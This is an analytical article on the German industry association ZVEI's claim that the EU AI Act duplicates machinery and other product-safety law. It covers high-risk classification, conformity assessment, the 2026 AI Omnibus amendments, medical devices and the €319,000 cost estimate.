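# ZVEI on double regulation between the EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

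## How EU law covers a machine that contains AI

Double regulation (*Doppelregulierung*) is the term that ZVEI, the German electrical and digital industry association, uses for an overlap between two kinds of European Union (EU) law. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems in general. Product-safety laws, most of them older, set requirements for machines, lifts, medical devices and other goods, whatever technology they contain. A product that contains AI can fall under both, and ZVEI holds that the AI Act then regulates again what product law already regulates. In July 2026 the EU changed the rules with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (AI Omnibus), which gave ZVEI most of what it wanted for machinery, but not for medical devices or radio equipment. ZVEI's argument is about the law before that amendment, so this section describes the earlier law first.

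ZVEI has represented the German electro and digital industry since 1918. According to ZVEI's *Tasks and Objectives*, it has 1,100 member companies, and the sector employed about 873,000 people in Germany at the end of 2025 and turned over €225.1 billion that year. ZVEI's fact sheet *German Electro and Digital Industry* (2026) puts industrial goods such as automation, energy technology and medical engineering at 81% of the product range and consumer goods at 6%. Many makers of industrial goods already have to comply with EU product law before they can sell their products, and the AI Act may also apply when they add AI.

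### The New Legislative Framework

Much of EU product-safety law follows one model, the New Legislative Framework (NLF). The model goes back to a 1985 Council resolution, and a 2008 decision provides the common elements that the individual laws share.

The law contains only essential requirements, which are results that a product must achieve. For example, people must be able to operate, adjust and maintain a machine without risk to anyone, even if they misuse it in ways the manufacturer could have foreseen. Harmonised standards set out the technical details, such as how strong a guard must be or how quickly a blade must stop. European standardisation organisations write these standards at the European Commission's request, and references to them are published in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities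 presume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who chooses another technical solution must show in the technical file that it meets the requirements.

A manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment before selling a product. It assesses the risks, designs the product to remove or reduce them, draws up the technical documentation and then follows the procedure the law prescribes for that kind of product. The 2008 decision offers eight main procedures, called modules A to H. In Module A, the manufacturer does the whole assessment alone. Most of the others involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. The EU's general guide to product rules, cited in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), describes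 Module A as meant for simple, low-risk products, but machinery law uses it much more widely.

Finally, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product, and affixes the CE mark. No public authority approves the machine beforehand. Market surveillance authorities check products once they are on sale, and the manufacturer must keep the documents available for them for at least ten years.

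### The Machinery Regulation

For machines, the NLF law is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Until then the directive governs new machines, although the regulation's rules on notified bodies have applied since January 2024. The EU chose a regulation, which binds companies directly, because member states can implement a directive in different ways.

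AI was another reason for the change. In the recitals, the numbered reasons before the articles, the European Union cited a 2020 Commission report on AI, the internet of things and robotics. The report had found gaps in product-safety law, including the 2006 directive, and the legislature concluded that the new regulation should cover the safety risks of new digital technologies. This gives ZVEI's case some support, because it means the EU rewrote machinery law with AI in mind a year before it adopted the AI Act, but it does not show whether the rewrite went far enough.

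Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, which has two parts, determines how much outside scrutiny a machine needs. If a machine is in neither part, the manufacturer uses self-assessment (Module A).

Manufacturers cannot self-assess products in the six categories in Part A, which include vehicle servicing lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. They can choose between three routes. A notified body examines a specimen of the design and the manufacturer then keeps production in line with it (Modules B and C), or the body approves and monitors the company's quality system (Module H), or it examines each unit (Module G). Two of the six categories concern AI. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure a safety function. The other covers machines that contain such a system, for which the notified body has to assess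 only that system. The European Union justified the stricter treatment by citing these systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, which might make harm more likely and more severe.

Part B contains nineteen categories, including various woodworking saws, metal presses and "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". The manufacturer may self-assess such a product if it follows harmonised standards that are specific to its category and cover all the relevant requirements. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when standards have not been produced, are also accepted. The standards are voluntary in principle, but a manufacturer that uses neither them nor common specifications needs a notified body, which is an outside assessor.

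The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A recital excludes software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. A model that keeps adjusting itself in use clearly belongs in Part A. The status of a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes is less clear, because its behaviour comes from machine learning but it no longer learns. The recital suggests that such a model is excluded, though one could argue that the recital was meant for ordinary programmed software.

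### The AI Act as adopted in 2024

The AI Act is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), in force since 1 August 2024. Apart from a short list of prohibited practices, its strictest rules are those for high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as biometric identification. For AI in products, Article 6(1) decides, and it has two conditions that must both hold:

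- the AI system is intended as a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws in the Act's own Annex I, or is itself such a product;
- that product law requires a third-party conformity assessment for the product.

The 2024 text of the AI Act defined a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The AI Omnibus has since narrowed the wording. The second half of the 2024 definition includes AI whose purpose is not safety. The European Commission gives the example of a model that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. It is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. A model that only schedules the heating is not, because a malfunction could at worst leave a room cold or raise the bill.

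The third-party condition makes classification under the AI Act depend on how risk is assessed under each product law. This is straightforward for Part A of the Machinery Regulation. It is harder for Part B, because a product does not clearly "require" a third party when its manufacturer can avoid one by following standards. In the draft it published on 19 May 2026, the Commission says that the manufacturer's choice of procedure does not affect the classification, and that compulsory use of standards is a form of scrutiny equivalent to an outside check. On this reading, AI safety components of products in either part are high-risk. The Commission can cite the EU's toy safety regulation of 2025, where the legislature adopted the same reading for toys, but the wording of Article 6(1) does not clearly support it. In a companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI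 general principles* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A high-risk classification brings a set of duties for the provider, the company that develops the AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name:

- Article 9: run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life.
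- Article 10: train, validate and test the model on data that meet quality criteria.
- Article 11: draw up technical documentation before sale.
- Article 12: build in automatic logging of events.
- Article 13: give users the information they need to interpret the output and use the system properly.
- Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene.
- Article 15: reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
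- Article 17: maintain a documented quality management system in the company.

Whether these articles bind a manufacturer directly depends on which section of Annex I lists the product law. In the 2024 text, Section A listed twelve NLF laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. For these products, the high-risk rules apply directly, alongside the product law. Section B listed eight other laws, including those on cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. An AI system in a car can also be high-risk, but Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly to its maker. The AI Act amended the car and aviation laws so that the Commission must take the requirements in those articles into account when it writes detailed rules under these laws.

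A carmaker follows one body of law and has no duties under Articles 9 to 15 until the Commission writes AI rules into that law. Under the 2024 text, a machine builder had to follow two bodies of law from the day the high-risk rules applied.

### A robot arm under both laws

For example, a manufacturer might sell a robot arm with a gripper for stacking boxes in a warehouse where people also work. A camera monitors the floor around the arm, and a machine-learned model uses the images to detect when a person comes too close and stop the arm. After installation, the model keeps adjusting to the site's light and layout.

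Under the Machinery Regulation, the arm is a machine because it has a drive, linked parts that move, and a specific application. A bare arm without a tool or a task would probably count as partly completed machinery, which has a lighter procedure and no CE mark. The model ensures a safety function and evolves in use, so the arm falls into Part A of Annex I and a notified body must assess the detection system.

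Under the AI Act of 2024, the model is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The European Commission gives almost the same example, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment, so the model meets both conditions of Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Because machinery was listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, Articles 9 to 15 and 17 would have applied to this arm directly, on top of the Machinery Regulation. They would not have applied to a second model in the same arm that only counted the boxes.

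However, the result can change if the manufacturer freezes the model before delivery, assuming that a frozen model is not "self-evolving". If a supplier sells the camera and frozen model separately, as a protective device that detects people, the device belongs in Part B, and on the Commission's reading it is still high-risk. If the arm's own manufacturer builds the frozen model in, there may be no entry in Annex I that fits, because the Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as something placed on the market independently. The manufacturer would then self-assess the whole machine, so the third-party condition would not be met and the high-risk rules would not apply. The overlap that ZVEI complains of existed under the 2024 text, but it affected fewer machines than the phrase "AI in machinery" suggests, and nobody could say with confidence how many.

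No machine builder has ever had to comply with both sets of requirements. On the original timetable, the Machinery Regulation would have applied from January 2027 and the AI Act's rules for high-risk products from 2 August 2027. The AI Omnibus entered into force before either date, on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to Section B and postponed the product rules to 2 August 2028. Companies may well have already spent money preparing.

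### The argument in four claims

ZVEI set out its position in July 2025 in a two-page paper, *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen* (roughly, "unleash the potential of industrial AI, reduce double regulation"). ZVEI makes four claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

1. Product law already covers the risks. ZVEI writes that existing NLF laws, along with the EU's new product liability directive, already take in the use of AI in various areas, and that industrial AI therefore differs from AI in fields that had no regulation before.
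2. Manufacturers face a duplicate assessment. The paper does not spell this out, but the word *Doppelregulierung* implies it: the same product has to prove itself under two laws.
3. The cost is high. Here ZVEI offers a survey in which 85% of companies said that the AI Act in its current form does not increase competitiveness, and 65% did not yet know how they would implement it. The paper gives no sample size and no estimate in euros. The 65% figure is evidence of uncertainty, and the 85% figure is weak evidence of anything, since few people expect a safety law to make them more competitive.
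4. The AI requirements belong in product law. ZVEI wants the EU to exempt every product under the laws in the AI Act's Annex I. Where AI-specific requirements are necessary and still missing, it wants them written into the law for that sector, without going beyond what the AI Act demands.

ZVEI makes a shorter version of the fourth claim in *Rahmenbedingungen für Industrial AI verbessern* (2025), its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister). It asks for the exemption but does not mention moving the requirements. An exemption alone would leave each product with only the AI requirements in its own law, and while machinery law has some, the laws for other products may have very few.

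## Whether machinery law already covers the risks of AI

ZVEI made the first of its four claims in its comments on the Commission's draft of the AI Act. ZVEI (2021) wrote that existing laws "such as the Machinery Directive or the Medical Devices Regulation" already covered the safety risks of AI embedded in products. It added that functional constraints keep many products within their intended purpose. In *Verschlankung des AI Acts* (roughly, "slimming down the AI Act"), a paper from June 2025, ZVEI makes the stronger claim that the AI Act does little to promote safety and health, because NLF laws already ensure both, "ob mit oder ohne KI" (with or without AI).

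ZVEI's claim that machinery law already covers the risks of AI had a much better basis in 2025 than in 2021, because the law changed between the two papers. In 2021 ZVEI was defending the 2006 Machinery Directive, in which the Commission had already found gaps. By 2025 it could cite the Machinery Regulation, which has rules on machine learning.

ZVEI is right in the sense that machinery law already requires manufacturers to deal with every way a machine can injure someone, whatever the cause. A robot arm that hits a worker because a model failed to recognise her is as unsafe under that law as one that hits her because of a broken wire.

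Machinery law does not necessarily require the same things as the AI Act. In 2021 ZVEI complained that the proposed rules on risk and quality management, logging, data governance and post-market monitoring "go far beyond the NLF", the EU's general framework for product law, so they cannot simply repeat that law. ZVEI is really objecting that these rules are unnecessary because, in its view, product law achieves enough safety without them.

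### Comparing the requirements

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the safety requirements for machines, and Annex IV lists the contents of the technical file. The table compares both annexes, as adopted in 2023, with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, and with the related rule on how long to keep logs.

| Subject | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Assessment of all hazards before sale, including foreseeable ones from a system that evolves in use | Risk management throughout the system's life, covering health, safety and fundamental rights |
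| Training data | Description of the data in the technical file, where appropriate, if sensor data control safety | Quality criteria for training, validation and test data, and a check for bias |
| Documentation | Risk assessment, test results and, if an authority needs it, the source code of safety software | Design, development, data and performance of the AI system |
| Logs | Interventions and safety software versions for five years; for self-evolving systems, data on safety decisions for one year | Automatic record of events, kept for at least six months |
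| Information for users | Remaining risks and any training needed; self-evolving machines must communicate planned actions | Capabilities, limits and accuracy of the system |
| Human control | Emergency stop; self-evolving machines must be correctable at all times | Means for people to understand, override and stop the system |
| Accuracy and robustness | No hazards from faults or logic errors; limits on what a machine may change while learning | An appropriate, declared level of accuracy; resilience to errors |
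| Attacks | Protection of critical software and data against corruption and foreseeable malicious attempts | Protection that extends to manipulated training data and inputs |

The overlap is largest in the last three rows, where machinery law is sometimes stricter. Under machinery law, errors in the logic of a control system "shall not lead to hazardous situations", whereas the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. No machine-learned detector could meet the machinery rule if it were taken literally, because all of them make some errors. In practice a manufacturer would have to rely on a general principle in Annex III that a machine must come as close to the objective as the state of the art allows.

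The two laws have similar logging rules, but the rules serve different purposes. Under the Machinery Regulation, data on safety decisions serve only to prove conformity when an authority asks for them. Under the AI Act, logs also help the provider and user monitor the system in operation. A manufacturer could probably build one logging system for both laws, but it would have to record more than machinery law requires.

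The two laws' risk management rules differ mainly in timing. Machinery law requires the machine builder to assess risks before sale and anticipate how a self-evolving system might change, while the AI Act requires the provider to keep updating the assessment with experience from the field. ZVEI thought assessment before sale had proved adequate, and warned that suppliers often have no access to data from the finished product. It also objected that the 2021 proposal did not specify which risks counted, and asked the EU to limit them to health, safety and fundamental rights, as the 2024 text does.

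The clearest gap in machinery law concerns training data. The Machinery Regulation requires some manufacturers to describe their data but sets no standard the data must meet. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and requires the provider to look for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

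In 2021, ZVEI heavily criticised the Commission's draft of this article, which required data sets to be "free of errors and complete". ZVEI argued that no real data set is free of errors, that perfect data do not guarantee a safe model, and that developers sometimes need faulty data for testing. These were good objections, and the legislature softened the final text, which requires complete and error-free data only "to the best extent possible". ZVEI also wanted to leave data governance to technical standards, which can keep up with the state of the art. That might work, but in proposing it ZVEI accepts that someone has to write requirements for data.

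### What the AI Act would add for the robot arm

Most of the machinery requirements in the table apply to the warehouse arm whose model keeps adjusting after installation. The manufacturer has to show that the arm stops when a person comes too close or the camera fails. The manufacturer must also prevent the model from adjusting to the site in a way that makes the protected zone too small. The arm must stay within its defined task and movement space and record the data behind its safety decisions. A notified body would check all of this.

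However, if nearly all the training images showed adults standing upright in high-visibility vests, the model might miss someone crouching in dark clothes. Under machinery law, this is a defect for which the manufacturer is responsible. But nobody can test the finished arm with every combination of posture, clothing and light, so the defect could easily go undetected. Article 10 would have required the manufacturer to look for the gap in the data before training or testing the model. A careful notified body might ask about the data anyway, but the Machinery Regulation contains no criteria for judging the answer.

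Fundamental rights make less difference here. The Machinery Regulation protects human health and safety and, where appropriate, animals, property and the environment, but it does not cover discrimination or privacy. If the model detects wheelchair users less reliably than others, that is a safety defect and possibly discrimination, but machinery law addresses only the defect. The camera also films workers, but data protection law governs that with or without the AI Act. ZVEI can reasonably argue that the gap in fundamental rights protection is small for a typical industrial machine.

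Machinery law may overlap much less with the AI Act if the manufacturer freezes the model before delivery. Several of the AI-specific machinery rules, including the duty to record safety decisions, cover only "self-evolving behaviour or logic". If a frozen model does not count as self-evolving, a supplier that sells a frozen person-detection model as a separate device would have faced relatively little duplication and many new requirements from the AI Act. Manufacturers may well prefer frozen models for safety functions because they are easier to test, so this case could be common, which would weaken ZVEI's claim.

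### The legislature's mixed answer

The EU legislature gave ZVEI two answers in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus. In recital 37, it lists risks specific to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. It concludes there that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, but in recital 42 it writes that applying the AI Act together with the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps".

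These statements are compatible if recital 37 is about the purpose of the AI Act and recital 42 is about its effect on machine builders. The comparison above supports that reading, because the laws cover several of the same subjects but the AI Act adds something on most of them. The legislature also accepts in recital 5 that product law can, in certain cases, protect people at least as well as the AI Act does.

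The legislature's changes to the law are better evidence than its recitals. It moved machinery to Section B, as ZVEI wanted, but it also ordered the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act. If Annex III had already covered these requirements, there would have been little to add. The move was a political compromise, so it does not prove that every added requirement is necessary, but the legislature clearly did not consider existing machinery law sufficient.

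VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, also disagrees with ZVEI, though it has an interest in the matter because it sells advice on complying with these laws. VDE's *EU's Multilayer Product-Safety Framework for AI Systems* (2026) describes the EU's laws on data and cybersecurity as overlapping but not duplicating each other, because each approaches the subject from a different angle. But VDE acknowledges that companies can end up with duplicate documentation and inconsistent risk assessments.

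Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who work at the German accreditation body DAkkS but write in a personal capacity, go further. They argue that the AI Act relies too much on product law and that its risk classification therefore neglects risks specific to AI. For example, the frozen model built into the arm might fall outside the high-risk rules even though a mistake could injure someone just as badly.

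### Two definitions of a safety component

ZVEI also objects that the two laws define "safety component" differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component is a physical or digital part that is meant to fulfil a safety function, is "independently placed on the market", endangers people if it fails, and is not needed for the machine to work. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, it is enough that a component fulfils a safety function or that its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

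The AI Act defines "safety component" more broadly than the Machinery Regulation in three ways. It includes parts that the manufacturer builds in, it requires either a safety function or danger from failure rather than both, and it includes danger to property. ZVEI concluded in 2025 that the same product, in the same risk assessment, could be a safety component under one law but not the other. It added that companies spend considerable effort just finding out whether the high-risk rules apply to them.

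ZVEI's *Für einen funktionierenden digitalen Binnenmarkt* (roughly, "for a functioning digital single market"), a paper from September 2024, proposes that, for machinery, the definition in the Machinery Regulation should decide whether AI is high-risk. The European Commission took the opposite view in its draft guidelines of May 2026, which treat the AI Act's definition as independent of all others, so that one meaning applies in every sector. The Commission also holds that a part sold separately can meet the definition, whereas ZVEI had assumed that the AI Act covers only parts that are not sold separately.

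The conflict is real, but ZVEI's solution would have produced odd results. The machinery definition mainly serves to identify parts that need their own CE mark when sold separately. If it also decided what counts as high-risk AI, the arm's detection model would be a safety component when the manufacturer bought it from a supplier but not when the manufacturer developed it in-house, even though the danger to workers is the same. The Machinery Regulation avoids this result for self-evolving systems, because Part A of its Annex I lists both separate and built-in ones.

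The AI Omnibus kept the AI Act's definition and made it more precise. The European Union changed four provisions:

- Article 3(14) now specifies that a part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
- Article 6(1a) excludes AI that people use solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
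- Article 6(1b) brings such a system back in if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Article 6(1c) disregards outside assessments that a product needs only because of other risks, such as radio interference.

The AI Act's concept of a safety function is now close to the Machinery Regulation's, but the two laws still define a safety component differently. This difference matters even after the move to Section B, because Article 6(1) of the AI Act will still determine which AI in machines must meet the new requirements in machinery law.

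### Three test cases

The person-detection model that stops the arm remains a safety component under the AI Act after the amendment. Whether it counts as one under the Machinery Regulation still depends on whether someone sells it separately.

In 2021 ZVEI warned that the word "property" would make simple quality and predictive-maintenance applications high-risk. ZVEI did not mention the condition in Article 6(1) that the product must require third-party conformity assessment, which most machines do not. But the warning was justified for some products, such as the metal presses in Part B of the machinery list, at least on the Commission's reading of that condition.

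Whether the model is a safety component depends largely on what it monitors. If it predicts wear in the arm's gripper so that the warehouse can order spare parts in time, a mistake might cause downtime or break the gripper. Under the 2024 text, one could argue that the model is a safety component because a broken gripper is damage to property. Article 6(1a) now appears to exclude the model, and Article 6(1b) does not include it again, because that paragraph refers only to health and safety. If the model instead monitors the brake that holds the arm up during a power cut, it remains a safety component. The European Commission's draft lists detecting wear in safety-related parts as a safety function.

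ZVEI has not got everything it wanted on this point, because the word "property" is still in Article 3(14). AI that fits none of the functions in Article 6(1a) might therefore still qualify because of property damage alone.

In optical quality control, a camera that looks for scratches on phone cases is not a safety component. The Commission had already taken this view in its draft, and the amendment puts it into law. A camera that checks car brake discs for cracks is harder to classify. If it misses a crack, somebody could die, but the danger comes from the disc, not the inspection machine. The Commission's draft refers to danger "in the product context", which suggests that only hazards from the machine containing the AI count. Article 6(1b) has no such limit. The question may rarely matter, because an ordinary inspection machine is in neither part of the machinery list and so fails the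 third-party condition.

### Radio equipment

Article 6(1c) solves a problem that ZVEI raised in 2021. The Radio Equipment Directive covers products with wireless functions such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. If the manufacturer has not applied the relevant harmonised standards, the directive can require an outside assessment for the use of radio spectrum or for additional requirements such as network protection. For ordinary health and safety risks, the manufacturer can always assess the product itself.

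In a wireless alarm that uses AI to recognise gas leaks, the AI is a safety component. If the alarm's radio needs an outside assessment, the whole product "requires" one, so on a literal reading of the 2024 text the AI is high-risk, even though no outside body has to check how well it recognises gas. ZVEI called this inconsistent and asked the EU to take the directive off the AI Act's list.

Lawyers and officials disagreed about which AI components are high-risk. Inside Privacy's *When is a safety component of radio equipment a high-risk AI system* takes a narrower view than the literal one, under which AI that protects health and safety is not high-risk because the Radio Equipment Directive requires no outside assessment for that purpose. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission treated AI cybersecurity components in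 wireless devices as high-risk. ZVEI complained in June 2025 that a July 2024 Commission draft on the two laws was contradictory, would have greatly increased the number of high-risk systems by accident, and was still unfinished almost a year later.

Under Article 6(1c), an assessment that concerns only radio spectrum no longer counts, so the AI in the gas alarm is not high-risk. The same should hold for assessments that concern only privacy or fraud. This is less clear for assessments of the directive's requirement that certain devices give access to emergency services, since a failure there could lead to deaths. The directive remains in Section A, so any high-risk AI in radio equipment must still meet Articles 9 to 15 directly.

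## Whether manufacturers face two conformity assessments, and at what cost

In April 2026, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Omnibus, ZVEI wrote in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (roughly, "industrial AI in the AI Omnibus") that manufacturers must carry out "zwei getrennte Konformitätsbewertungen" (two separate conformity assessments) for one product, one under the AI Act and one under product law. DIGITALEUROPE, the European association of the digital industry, went further and wrote that the two procedures "cannot be merged into one" in its *Q&A* (2026), which ZVEI lists among its sources.

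### One procedure or two

Under Article 43(3) of the 2024 text of the AI Act, the manufacturer of a Section A product would have followed a single assessment procedure, the one in its product law, which would also have covered the AI requirements. The product's notified body could have checked both sets of requirements, provided the authorities had confirmed its independence and its competence in AI. Article 8(2) also allowed manufacturers to include their AI tests and documents in the files and procedures that product law already required.

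Both associations acknowledge this later in the same papers, so their claim of two separate assessments is wrong if taken literally. They then give three arguments for a weaker claim, that Articles 8(2) and 43(3) bring little relief.

- **Overlapping duties.** Article 43(3) adds the AI requirements in full, even where product law already contains similar ones. A notified body can check both at once, but the manufacturer must still show that it meets each of them.
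- **Too few notified bodies.** DIGITALEUROPE reports that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices intended to seek designation under the AI Act. A manufacturer whose usual body is not qualified must switch, wait or hire a second one.
- **Missing standards.** Some product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. Article 43(3) keeps that option open only if the manufacturer also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

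The argument about missing standards is the strongest, because it follows directly from the wording of the law. The argument about notified bodies is plausible, and a manufacturer that had to hire a second body would face two assessments. But the figure describes intentions in one sector, and neither association gives one for machinery. The argument about overlapping duties is correct, but one test or document can often serve both laws, so the extra work is mainly finding out where they differ and meeting the additional AI requirements.

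### The robot arm under the 2024 procedure

If the warehouse arm's detection model keeps adjusting after installation, the arm is in Part A of the machinery list and needs a notified body with or without the AI Act. Under the 2024 text, its manufacturer would have taken these steps:

1. Add the AI documents, such as the description of the training data, to the arm's technical file.
2. Apply to a notified body under one of the three routes in the Machinery Regulation.
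3. Let that body check the detection system against both the Machinery Regulation and Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act.
4. Sign the declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark.

Harmonised AI standards would have made this arm easier to assess, without changing who assessed it. For example, a standard could set out how to check whether the training images represent the people who work in warehouses. Without one, the manufacturer would have had to justify its own method, and the notified body to judge that method with no agreed benchmark.

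Standards matter much more if a supplier sells the camera with a frozen model as a separate protective device. The device is in Part B, and on the Commission's reading it is high-risk. If harmonised standards had covered both the machinery and the AI requirements, the supplier could have done the assessment itself. If they had covered only the machinery requirements, it would have needed a notified body solely because of the AI Act. It would still have gone through one assessment, but probably at a higher price.

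### Standards, deadlines and self-assessment

ZVEI wrote in June 2025 that the first AI standards had been due at the end of 2024 and that it expected them about two years late. In its November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission acknowledged that standards were missing and that member states were late in designating assessment bodies, and warned that such delays could significantly raise compliance costs. The legislature still described the standards as delayed in July 2026. Publishing them may not solve the problem, because DIGITALEUROPE expects the first general AI standards to cover only part of the legal requirements.

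In June 2025, ZVEI asked for the AI Act's deadlines to depend on the standards, with 24 months between publication and application. If the EU refused, ZVEI wanted manufacturers to at least be allowed to use self-assessment (Module A) until the standards were available. Otherwise, it argued, requests to notified bodies would rise suddenly and unpredictably.

The first request is reasonable, since companies cannot design a product to a standard that does not exist. But a deadline that depends entirely on standards could move back indefinitely, and companies help write the standards. The request for self-assessment is harder to defend, because it would remove the outside check on a safety function while there is no agreed way to test it. ZVEI is right that compulsory outside assessment does not automatically make products safer, but it offers no evidence that self-assessment would be as safe.

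The AI Omnibus instead sets a fixed date, 2 August 2028. Manufacturers therefore get the 24 months ZVEI asked for only for standards published by 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus entered into force. The Commission must also request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law together.

The European Union also rewrote Article 43(3), which now matters for products still in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under the new text, manufacturers need not choose a third-party procedure "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system as a safety component". As before, however, they can self-assess based on standards only if standards or common specifications cover all the AI requirements.

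These two provisions are difficult to reconcile. The recitals suggest that a high-risk classification does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body, but that a manufacturer who self-assesses must rely on standards for both laws. On that reading, manufacturers still cannot self-assess without AI standards, and ZVEI did not get its interim solution. A manufacturer could argue the opposite, with some support from the wording of the sentence about third parties.

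The amendment should ease the shortage of notified bodies. A body can apply once for designation under both the AI Act and product law, where the product law provides for this. Bodies already working under product law can assess AI requirements if the authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this interim power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the product rules apply. The article sets only an application deadline, so a body that has applied could perhaps continue after the 18 months.

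The new Article 43(3) may add work because it expressly makes the manufacturer's quality management system part of the assessment, although manufacturers can build the AI aspects into the system they already have.

### Medical devices

Medical devices, which remain in Section A, are ZVEI's clearest case of overlap. Both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act require their manufacturers to run a risk management system. A harmonised standard, EN ISO 14971:2019, already exists for the medical requirement, and ZVEI complains that manufacturers now have to work out which of the AI Act's requirements go beyond it. A draft Commission FAQ on the two laws contained about 40 questions, but ZVEI says it still left some points open.

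The AI Act allows a manufacturer to integrate AI risks into its existing risk management instead of setting up a second system. A maker of diagnostic software, for example, could add biased training data to the hazards it already tracks. *Navigating Compliance Considerations Under the AI Act for AI-Driven Medical Devices*, by the law firm Timelex, also finds that many of the AI Act's duties match existing medical rules, including those on quality management, technical documentation and instructions for use.

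The different notions of acceptable risk are a more serious problem. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the AI Act requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, whereas medical law accepts a risk if the clinical benefit justifies it. For example, diagnostic software could refuse to give a result whenever an X-ray is unclear. This is technically feasible and would prevent some wrong diagnoses, but would also deprive other patients of a useful result. Under medical law, the manufacturer could decide that a result with a warning does more good.

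DIGITALEUROPE concludes that a manufacturer cannot satisfy both laws. This probably goes too far, because Article 9 of the AI Act also allows acceptable remaining risks, and withholding a diagnosis can itself endanger health. But the manufacturer would have to justify the same decision under two tests, and the authorities might disagree with one of the justifications. Software updates raise a similar difficulty, because the two laws differ on which changes require a new assessment.

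*Cost-savings* (2025), a European Commission staff paper, describes bottlenecks at medical notified bodies and high compliance costs for small firms under medical law alone, before any of the AI Act's high-risk rules applied. The AI Omnibus partly addresses the overlap between the AI Act and product law. It requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where manufacturers of Section A products can disregard AI Act requirements because product law protects people at least as well.

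### What the €319,000 measures

ZVEI says the Commission itself expects additional compliance costs of up to €319,000 for a single high-risk AI product. The figure comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021). They wrote it for the Commission but state that it reflects only their own views. They estimated what a company with 100 employees would pay to bring one AI product to market if a notified body audited the company's quality management system. The table groups their figures in euros.

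| Type of cost | No quality system yet | Existing quality system |
|---|---|---|
| One-off, per company: setting up or upgrading the quality system | 84,900–164,900 | 9,650 |
| One-off, per company: outside audit of that system | 32,550–65,100 | 32,550–65,100 |
| One-off, per company: information security system and its audit | 62,550 | 62,550 |
| One-off, per product: documentation | 10,000–30,000 | 10,000–30,000 |
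| One-off, per product: review by the notified body | 3,000–7,500 | 3,000–7,500 |
| Every year, per company: audit and oversight | 71,400 | 71,400 |

Renda and colleagues scaled the costs down for a company with 50 employees and no quality system, and estimated €216,000 to €319,000 for the first year. Their method implies that about €219,000 of the upper figure is a one-off cost for the company and €71,000 is an annual cost. Only about €28,000 depends on the product, so a second AI product would not cost another €319,000.

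In May 2024, ZVEI explained in *Aus Fehlern lernen* (roughly, "learning from mistakes") that its figure of about €300,000 was for a 50-person company's first year, although the heading already read "per product". By 2026, ZVEI had dropped the explanation.

Many established manufacturers already have a quality system. For a 50-person company with one, Renda and colleagues estimate a cost of €159,000 to €202,000. This includes €62,400 for oversight, which they describe elsewhere as indistinguishable from normal practice in such companies. Without the oversight cost, the range is about €97,000 to €140,000. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff considered it "misleading" to count the cost of a quality system, because most companies making AI already have one.

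The estimates could also be too low, as ZVEI suspects. Renda and colleagues left out external legal advice and the cost of entering the market late. Most experts at their workshop also thought the assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The figures for quality systems come largely from interviews with one expert at Philips, though six of eleven workshop respondents found them the most realistic. He based them on medical devices, so they may not fit machinery well.

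### How much of the cost is duplication

The study also contains an estimate much closer to ZVEI's complaint. Renda and colleagues compared assessing one AI system separately with assessing it inside an existing product procedure. The separate assessment costs €23,000 and the integrated one €16,800, because integration saves the manufacturer half the paperwork and the notified body half the testing time. On these figures, a second procedure adds €6,200 per AI system, about 2% of €319,000.

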